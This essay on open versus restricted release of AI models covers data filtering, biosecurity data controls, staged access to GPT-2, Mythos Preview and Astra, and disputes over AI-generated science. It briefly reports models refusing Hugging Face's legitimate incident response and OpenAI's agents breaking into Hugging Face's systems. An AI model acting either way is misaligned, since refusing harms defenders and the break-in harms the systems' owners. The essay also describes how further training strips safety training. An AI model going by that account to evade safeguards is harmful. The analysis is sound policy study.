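Circuit breaking did much worse once the researchers trained the models further. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. Companies routinely adapt open models to their own documents, so they could remove such a safeguard by accident. Training on Wikipedia did not affect the filtered models, which also withstood deliberate retraining on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

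A likely explanation is that safety training mostly hides what a model has learned, so a little more training can bring it back. A model trained on filtered data has to learn the subject from the beginning.

Deep Ignorance acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens involved are about 0.05% of what the models read in training, and each attempt took around 17 hours on two chips. Someone who could afford that much computing could probably afford more. The paper predicts that suitable training data will be the greater obstacle, and notes that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. If so, the safety of a filtered model depends on how hard it is to find the missing data.

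### Where filtering falls short

A filtered model can still use information that someone supplies while running it. The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, and a model with web search could find such passages itself. Deep Ignorance argues that a person with the same search tool could read the passage without a model's help. This is true of an expert, but a novice may need a model's explanation more than the passage itself.

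Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave better protection in several tests, including those with supplied passages. No defence the team tried withstood every combination of attacks.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing dangerous knowledge than for preventing toxic behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that their models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a model needs no precise facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request, while scientific knowledge comes from a small number of specialised documents. If so, the Apertus team's toxicity filter probably did less to make its model safe than a filter for weapons knowledge would have.

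The evidence comes from small models that performed worse than other open models of their size, and from multiple-choice questions. The leading models of 2026 can reason at length and use tools, so they might work out some of what a filter removed. Testing this would require filtered models of increasing size, which O'Brien and colleagues propose as future work.

### Filtering as a condition for open release

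A funder that wants open models could require the developer to filter hazardous topics out of the training data and test the model before publishing its weights. This would preserve most of the benefits of open release. Arc could still publish all of Evo 2's training data because it had already excluded the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but held back their dataset of filtered text as a precaution.

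A requirement like this would also make developers explain what they removed. Several large AI companies have mentioned filtering their training data. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the filtering was.

Filtering would be harder to apply to a multilingual project like Apertus. An English keyword list won't catch a paper in Korean, and a classifier needs labelled examples in each language it covers. Filtering may hardly work at all for cyberattacks, because much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming skill, and removing all the code from the training data would ruin the model for everyone else. Companies with that problem have instead restricted the release of the whole model.

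Developers also have to decide which data are hazardous. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who worked on Evo 2, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance and have to "make their best guess". Data that one developer leaves out also remain available to others, who may be less careful.

### Proposals to grade biological data by risk

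For both reasons, Pannu and others want to control the most dangerous data at the source. At a 2025 conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data that could help people use AI to make weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this as a general call for controls, which they then try to make specific, though some press reports say the researchers endorsed a particular framework.

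Their framework has five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs:

| Level | Kind of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open to everyone |
| BDL-1 | Basic data on viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed accounts, with a log of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users who have proved their identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses that infect humans | Users with approval for a specific purpose |
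| BDL-4 | Human viruses altered to be more dangerous than natural ones | Users who have passed screening in advance |

The proposal would keep data in the top two levels in secure research environments. A scientist sends code to a protected computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way, and NAIRR Secure offered American researchers something similar. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside the environment, so the model could never be open-weight.

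The authors nevertheless argue that their scheme would help open models. If attackers can't get the data they need for retraining, publishing a filtered model is less risky. The argument fits the evidence from Deep Ignorance, where a shortage of good data looked like the main barrier, but it depends on keeping the restricted data from leaking for many years.

The controls would cover only new data. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that trying to remove existing data from the internet would be futile and could harm public health. She expects most of the data for future biological models to come from experiments not yet done. The weakness is that attackers could still use data that is already available to download.

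Other proposals apply the same idea of graded access at different points:

- NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would grade the models, with stricter checks on who may use the riskier ones.
- *BioTIER* (2026) sorts biological content into three sets, so that a model can refuse the most dangerous questions from anyone, answer a middle group for verified researchers and answer the rest freely. This suits a model that its developer hosts, but not one that people can download and retrain.
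- Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, supports managed access largely for economic reasons. American biological data are scattered across systems that don't work together, and he wants a framework that would make them easier to combine as well as safer.

O'Brien and colleagues also mention that a company could train and host a filtered model, and connect it to a database of the missing knowledge only for trusted users. A filtered model's ability to use information supplied to it, otherwise a weakness, would then be useful.

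### What controls could cost public health

Health agencies track new variants of a virus by comparing genetic sequences from many countries. During an outbreak, laboratories often upload these sequences within 24 to 48 hours, according to Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database*. BDL-1 would cover the sequences, and even light checks could slow the uploads.

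Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, tests this exception against the events of 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, before anyone knew it would cause a pandemic. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it enters human cells, and vaccine developers used the results to choose their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4, and a panel of experts would have had to meet and waive the rules while the danger was still uncertain.

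The post is sympathetic to the framework, which makes its criticism more persuasive. One remedy would be to suspend the controls automatically when doctors report a new human pathogen and let a panel restore them later. But this would release the most sensitive data about the viruses that spread best, and nobody could withdraw it. Any rule has to accept either the risk of delay or the risk of an irreversible release. The case for an automatic exception is strong for genetic sequences, which are less dangerous and needed quickly, but much weaker for data from experiments that make a virus more dangerous.

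### Who gets in, and who decides

Secure environments are expensive, particularly if they need enough chips to train AI models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* concedes that small laboratories would struggle to comply and asks Congress to pay for a shared platform, with user fees covering some of the running costs. A rich university could afford those fees more easily than a small college or a laboratory in a poor country. Some of the proposed security checks would also take time to set up. One identifies users by how they type and needs months of observation before it works, which would be a problem for a visiting student.

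NTI wants transparent and consistent criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user, which would improve on DeepMind's terms for AlphaFold 3's weights. But any practical test is likely to rely partly on an applicant's institution, so researchers without a well-known employer will find it harder to prove they are trustworthy.

Experience with medical data suggests that delay is a danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses committees to screen requests for people's genetic information. Scientists have waited months for an answer and complained that some decisions looked arbitrary or seemed intended to block research that the committees disliked. Appeals are difficult or impossible.

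Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want deadlines for decisions and a right to appeal to an independent body. They propose that Congress create a Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification. The Board would review the most worrying experiments. Bloomfield and colleagues don't want NIH in charge permanently, because it funds much of the research and may be too close to the people it would regulate. A neutral board would be hard to assemble, since most people who know enough about dangerous viruses to sit on it have spent their careers studying them.

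The rules would reach further than Directive 189 because they would bind companies as well as recipients of government grants. A law from Congress would also satisfy the directive's condition for restricting unclassified research. If Congress doesn't act, the proposal is for NIH to write the first version of the rules, though it would probably have to find an existing law that permits this. Other countries would need similar rules, or researchers could publish the data from abroad.

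Yassif calls it an open question how much the controls should cover. The five levels rest on Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption that a model needs data on how viruses behave in order to predict that behaviour. This may be wrong, and they acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone. If larger models do the same, strict controls at BDL-3 and BDL-4 would achieve little, and governments would have to choose between accepting the risk and restricting ordinary sequences, which would do much more harm to public health. Bloomfield and colleagues call for experiments that include or exclude particular datasets and measure what a model can then do. Deep Ignorance provides the design for these, and a government laboratory could run them in a secure environment without releasing the models.

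## GPT-2, Mythos Preview and Astra: release to chosen partners first

Removing dangerous text from training data helps little when the dangerous skill is programming. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and each company offered its model's full abilities first to organisations it had chosen. OpenAI had tried something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with less than 1% of BLOOM's parameters.

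### Four sizes in nine months

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it had trained four sizes of the model but released only the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, explains that the company feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI also withheld the code and training data, which Synced (2019) called an unusual step. It released the larger versions in May, August and November so that it could study how people used each size before releasing the next.

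In the meantime, four research groups studied the unreleased models. Cornell University tested how readily people believe machine-written news. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output, and the University of Oregon worked on measuring its biases. Some partners received the model itself, while others received a secure interface for generating text.

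The partners paid nothing, but could use the model only for an approved purpose and could not pass it on. They had to update OpenAI every four weeks, write a final report, and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. Each agreement required long negotiations, and OpenAI concluded that no standard contract would suit everyone, though it published a template.

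### What the partners measured

For the Cornell research, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article and picked the most readable results. Readers judged the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. Stories from the two larger models reached around 75%, about the same as the real article.

Picking the best stories hides the bad ones, so Kreps and McCain repeated the study with a script in place of the human editor. They combined ratings of clarity, accuracy and believability into one score. OpenAI published the results with the largest model:

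| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Many readers noticed mistakes in the stories and explained them away.

The last step in size added only 0.19 points, and OpenAI wrote that this made it more inclined to publish the largest model. But the baseline for this comparison was the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had itself published three months earlier. If a developer only compares each model's risk with that of the one before, small increases can add up to almost any level of risk.

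The Middlebury researchers found that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies after further training on their texts. An existing detector missed most of this propaganda but almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. If it flagged even 1% or 2% of an account's posts, an investigator would therefore have grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI also built detectors for text generated by GPT-2. A simple detector was right 88% of the time on the smallest model's output and 74% of the time on the largest model's, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A better detector was about 95% accurate on the largest model's output. Three months earlier, OpenAI had estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate for everyday use.

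The difference matters because most writing is by people. Suppose that 10,000 of a million posts on a website are machine-written, and a detector is right about 95% of each kind. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 posts by people, so about five in six of the posts it flags are by people. If it were right about 99.9% of each kind, about one in eleven would be.

The findings on detection and propaganda were therefore reasons not to release the model. OpenAI released it anyway because it had seen useful applications and no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff had watched forums known for disinformation and found some talk of spam and phishing, but nobody writing the code to carry it out. The final report has results only from Cornell and Middlebury, whose researchers are among its co-authors. The groups in Texas and Oregon were still working when OpenAI released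 the largest model.

### Was the delay worth it?

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his own copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concede that withholding the largest model would not have stopped a motivated group.

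The harm was also speculative, but the delay immediately affected researchers without an agreement, who could not study the largest model for nine months. Some of them wanted it for defence. Researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2, who built the fake-news generator GROVER, argued that releasing large generators helps people build detectors. The delay may have prevented some misuse, so OpenAI's failure to find any doesn't show that the delay was pointless. OpenAI also had little hope of seeing what governments were doing with the model.

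OpenAI defended the process as useful practice. Larger models than GPT-2 had come out since August, but the company kept to its schedule to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process". Some developers followed its example. GROVER's makers held back their largest versions at first, and Hugging Face decided against releasing some of its models.

This is a better defence of the partner agreements than of withholding the largest model. The agreements produced measurements that OpenAI didn't have and a contract that others could copy, and it was sensible to learn how to write one while a mistake would do little harm. OpenAI could have done most of this even if it had already released the largest model.

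### Who got Mythos Preview

By 2026 there was evidence that the models could do harm. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic did not plan to offer the model to the public.

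Anthropic instead started a programme for defenders, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation. None of them was a university. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic didn't name them at the launch.

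Partners could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It asked them to share lessons with one another "to the extent they're able" and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had a smaller role. The Linux Foundation was a partner, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and individual maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme.

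In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were reportedly among those with access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

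### What the UK institute found

Anthropic had a commercial interest in promoting Mythos Preview, so the best early evidence about the model comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which gave it two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that no model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

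The second test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from the first survey to a full takeover. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

In May, a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the first version. It also finished a simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version had failed to do (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. The industrial result is better evidence of progress because no model had completed that simulation before.

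The simulated networks had no staff defending them and lacked many of the tools that real companies use. A model also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated. According to Epoch AI, they point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is about as good on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that its launch caused no catastrophe. These are fair reasons to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but they are weaker evidence about the danger, because an attack can take months to prepare and victims often find out late or keep quiet.

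### Astra's smaller circle

OpenAI rates its models' abilities under an internal policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working attacks without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

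Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and developed working attacks.

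These are OpenAI's own results, and a company benefits from announcing that its model is powerful. But OpenAI had delayed Astra by several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, which makes the rating harder to dismiss as publicity.

Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that the public could use Astra within days, but not for advanced cyber work. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and it refused 91.5% of those designed to get round its limits, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added classifiers and monitoring because the other 8.5% got through.

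At first, only a small group of "alpha testers" could use Astra's full cyber abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that the group included the US government and companies from OpenAI's existing programme for trusted security users. OpenAI declined to name the companies. It said it would watch how the model performed before admitting more users through Daybreak Blue, the tier for defenders in its Daybreak security programme.

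OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* later listed NATO, ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland as users of the company's cyber models, though not as alpha testers of Astra. ENISA used the models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions rely on, and the developers have fixed all four.

### The two periods compared

| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview | Astra's full cyber abilities |
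|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Readers' ratings and detection tests | Thousands of real flaws, UK government tests | OpenAI's tests on hardened software |
| First partners | Four academic research groups | About 50 organisations, mostly companies among those named | US government and unnamed companies |
| End date | None fixed, over in nine months | None | None |
| Duty to publish | Partners could publish after a safety review | Anthropic to report within 90 days | None announced |

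The case for restricting access is far stronger in 2026 than it was in 2019. But the 2019 partners joined to study the model, while most of the 2026 partners joined to use it. A political scientist at Cornell wants to publish how many people a model deceived, whereas a bank has strong reasons not to publish how many vulnerabilities a model found in its systems. Outsiders therefore learn about Mythos Preview mainly from Anthropic and from evaluators such as the UK institute.

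Anthropic kept its promise to report, publishing its first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), after 45 days. The update gave detailed totals, but Anthropic withheld most of the flaws themselves until users could install the fixes. *Path to Astra* promises a document on the model's safety tests but mentions no report on what the alpha testers find.

The missing end dates matter more now than in 2019. Anyone who downloaded GPT-2 could keep it, but Mythos Preview and Astra are available only as services, and their developers or a government can cut off access. In June 2026, for example, US export controls suspended all access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, although defenders were using it again by August.

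### Defenders' head start or incumbents' advantage?

Giving chosen partners early access to a model also protects many people outside that group. A flaw in Firefox affects every computer that runs it, so one repair helps all its users. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day.

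A head start helps defenders only if they repair the flaws they find. By late May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. Many of the reports were recent, and some fixes probably went uncounted, but several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Giving Mythos Preview to thousands more people would have produced more reports without adding anyone to handle them.

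Anthropic's spending did not match this problem well. The shortage was of people, but its donations came to $4 million, 4% of what it offered in usage credits. In August it added $35 million for open-source security, again in credits. Credits do help if the model writes the repairs, as OpenAI has tried. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, OpenAI prepared patches for 948 potential flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in a bug hunt that cost $1.2 million. A well-funded criminal group could pay for that, but few volunteer projects could.

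The companies that get access first also gain a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and a smaller rival without Mythos Preview had to compete with worse tools. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer the model to other participants through their cloud services. The developers benefit too, because partners who build their work around a model are likely to keep paying for it. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue.

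Restrictions can also hurt defenders directly. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, but the models refused, and it had to turn to an open-weight Chinese model. Defenders who follow the rules also have to wait for approval, and in November some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

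For a few months, the benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage that early access gives incumbents. A small security firm left out of the programme does lose, but its losses are smaller than the damage from an attack on a hospital network or a payment system, and its customers also benefit from the repairs. The balance shifts once attackers have similar models, because the restrictions then mostly hold back defenders. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. A programme with no end date could easily outlast its justification, so developers should set an end date and extend it only if they can show why.

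They can also let people benefit from a model without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that, since August, customers on the company's Enterprise plans have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask the model to write an attack. A small company with a subscription can now get much of what the launch partners got in April. On 6 October Anthropic also opened a programme that security teams can apply to, with three levels of access.

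A scanning service is of little use to academics who want to study how the model finds flaws, or whether it would attack a system without being told to. They need direct access to the model, preferably under terms like those of 2019, with a review limited to safety and a right to publish afterwards.

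## Universities that rely on closed company models

Most scientists who use a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) use it for work in their own subject rather than to study the model. A university that cannot train such a model can pay for access, receive it as a gift or apply for it through a programme such as NAIRR. In each case the company decides when to change or withdraw the model.

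### What NextGenAI's members get

In March 2025 OpenAI launched NextGenAI, a consortium with 15 institutions. Thirteen are universities or university systems, including Harvard, MIT, Oxford, Howard and Sciences Po, and the others are Boston Children's Hospital and the Boston Public Library. OpenAI committed $50 million in research grants, computing funds and API access to its models (*Introducing NextGenAI*, 2025).

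OpenAI didn't announce how it would divide the $50 million among members or how much of it was cash. An equal split would give each member about $3.3 million. Students, teachers and researchers could receive awards over the following months, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches $50M grant program to help fund academic research*.

Among the members, Oxford's Bodleian Library is using the API to transcribe rare texts. Researchers at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital hope to shorten the wait for a diagnosis, especially for patients with rare diseases. MIT staff and students can use the support to train and adapt models. They could inspect a model they trained themselves, but OpenAI keeps any of its models that they adapt through the API.

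OpenAI did not announce that it would receive any payment or rights to discoveries in return. It presented the consortium as an addition to ChatGPT Edu, the university version of its chatbot. The company benefits commercially because students who learn on its tools may keep using them at work, and researchers with hard problems show it where its models fail.

In the NextGenAI announcement, OpenAI didn't give an end date or say whether it may train on what members type into its models or review their papers before publication. The members' contracts may settle these questions. In 2019 OpenAI published a template of its agreement with the GPT-2 partners, but a doctoral student at a NextGenAI university has only the announcement to go on when deciding whether to upload an unpublished result.

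### The Copenhagen enzyme dispute

A biologist's complaint in September 2026 showed why such terms matter, though it involved Anthropic, not NextGenAI. On 23 September, Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the first result from a biology group it had formed that spring. About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA data for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They collected over 200,000 and narrowed them down to 20.

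In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent found a regular series of DNA repeats beside the gene for one of the enzymes. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART. The company's scientists gave the agents their initial instructions and later did the laboratory experiments.

That weekend Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years without publishing their work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had used Claude for three of those years to write code and draft manuscripts. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*,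 Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript on the enzymes. He feared that Anthropic had trained later models on them.

Anthropic replied on 27 September that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. It had already acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only to have discovered the repeats beside it. Mestre says his group also found the repeats, more than a year earlier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he told CNN that the two discoveries were "essentially the same finding".

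The two accounts are compatible. Mestre could have been first, and Claude could have found the repeats without his help, since anyone who examines that stretch of DNA can see them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. In October NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reported that there was no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work, but that the questions of originality and credit were still open.

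Anthropic's technical evidence doesn't settle the question either. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues use the session transcripts to argue that Claude found the system by reading the DNA directly. They also identify signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence about what happened during the search, but a model that had learned from Mestre's drafts would also have read the DNA and recognised the repeats. Only a search of the training data could show whether his drafts were there. Ai2 lets anyone search OLMo's training data, but outsiders can't search Claude's and have to rely on Anthropic's account.

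Scientists normally give credit to whoever publishes first, and Anthropic published first. Dated drafts could prove that Mestre knew about the system earlier, but a preprint would have protected his claim much better. He is moving to other companies' models, where he could face the same uncertainty. A university can avoid this uncertainty by running an open-weight model on its own machines, or reduce it with a contract that forbids training on its researchers' data and lets an auditor check compliance.

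Mathematicians made a similar accusation that month. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked for almost a year with the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its own model had solved it. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) reports Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI pressed ahead only after learning of their work. OpenAI denies this and says the two researchers' data could not have influenced its system. One mathematician said colleagues were growing reluctant to share unfinished work, so the suspicion may be making mathematics less open even if it is unfounded.

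### What OpenAI published in October

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, on the code-sharing site GitHub. An unreleased model had produced them after the company gave it roughly 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the families and special cases of another 27%.

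Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, was competing with that model without knowing it. On 27 September, GPT-6 Astra found a first proof of a conjecture for him and a colleague, and they spent ten days understanding and rewriting it. He then saw that OpenAI had just published a proof of the same conjecture. According to Bañuelos, Kogler posted his own paper four hours later and considers it much better than OpenAI's. This can happen to any university that relies on companies for models, because a company can use its next model before the university can.

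### Why nobody needs the model to check a Lean proof

Many of the results come with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. An ordinary proof skips steps that an expert can fill in, but a Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program checks that each one follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from something already proved. Anyone can download the files and run the check, and the result doesn't depend on how the proof was found or whether a person or a closed model wrote it.

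People still have to read the formal statement Lean has proved, because it can differ from the one a mathematician had in mind. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a valid proof that a − b is never negative, although that is false in ordinary arithmetic.

A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not match the accompanying paper. In one lemma, the paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves, so checking the code doesn't guarantee that the written argument is correct. Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

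A short statement makes such mismatches easier to rule out. The October release includes a claim that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The zeros of this function govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Leech and colleagues report that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which makes a mistake in translation unlikely. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check.

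### The results without a Lean proof

About 42% of the main results, or roughly 156 of the 372, came with a Lean proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Someone has to read the manuscript to check the rest. OpenAI had conceded in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that correctness in research-level problems is "hard to establish without expert review".

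Errors appeared within a day. A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

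Other manuscripts also depend on one another. The claimed answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions relies on two other new results in the release, so a referee has to check all three papers before trusting it. The problem is to determine whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions.

Checking so far has been slow and patchy. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had been verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. In late November, Infobae still put the formalised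 share at about 42% and reported that authors had corrected further papers whose flaws invalidated their conclusions.

The backlog could shrink quickly, because AI systems have become good at translating proofs into Lean. Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and by November the company said it could do this in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised a classification tens of thousands of pages long and reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Outsiders could use such systems on OpenAI's manuscripts. They wouldn't have to trust the translating model, since Lean checks the translated proof, but they would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript.

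OpenAI handled its next three results differently. On 26 October it announced, among other things, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain puzzles. According to Inc. Russia, three specialists, two of whom helped develop the hypothesis, are checking the disproof, and at their request OpenAI immediately published the text and a Lean version. But OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, until a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so nobody outside that process can yet check even the result.

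### Reproducing the process

Checking a result establishes whether the answer is right, while reproducing the process means running the same model on the same problem under the same conditions to see whether it reaches that answer again. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports Sutherland's reply that people should treat such claims as unverified "until and unless they release the model". A perfect Lean proof does not show how many attempts or how much human help it took.

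An independent advisory group had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used. OpenAI said each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, but it gave no figures for individual problems and didn't name the model. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the results, along with summaries of the model's attempts. Engadget reported that OpenAI had released no prompts.

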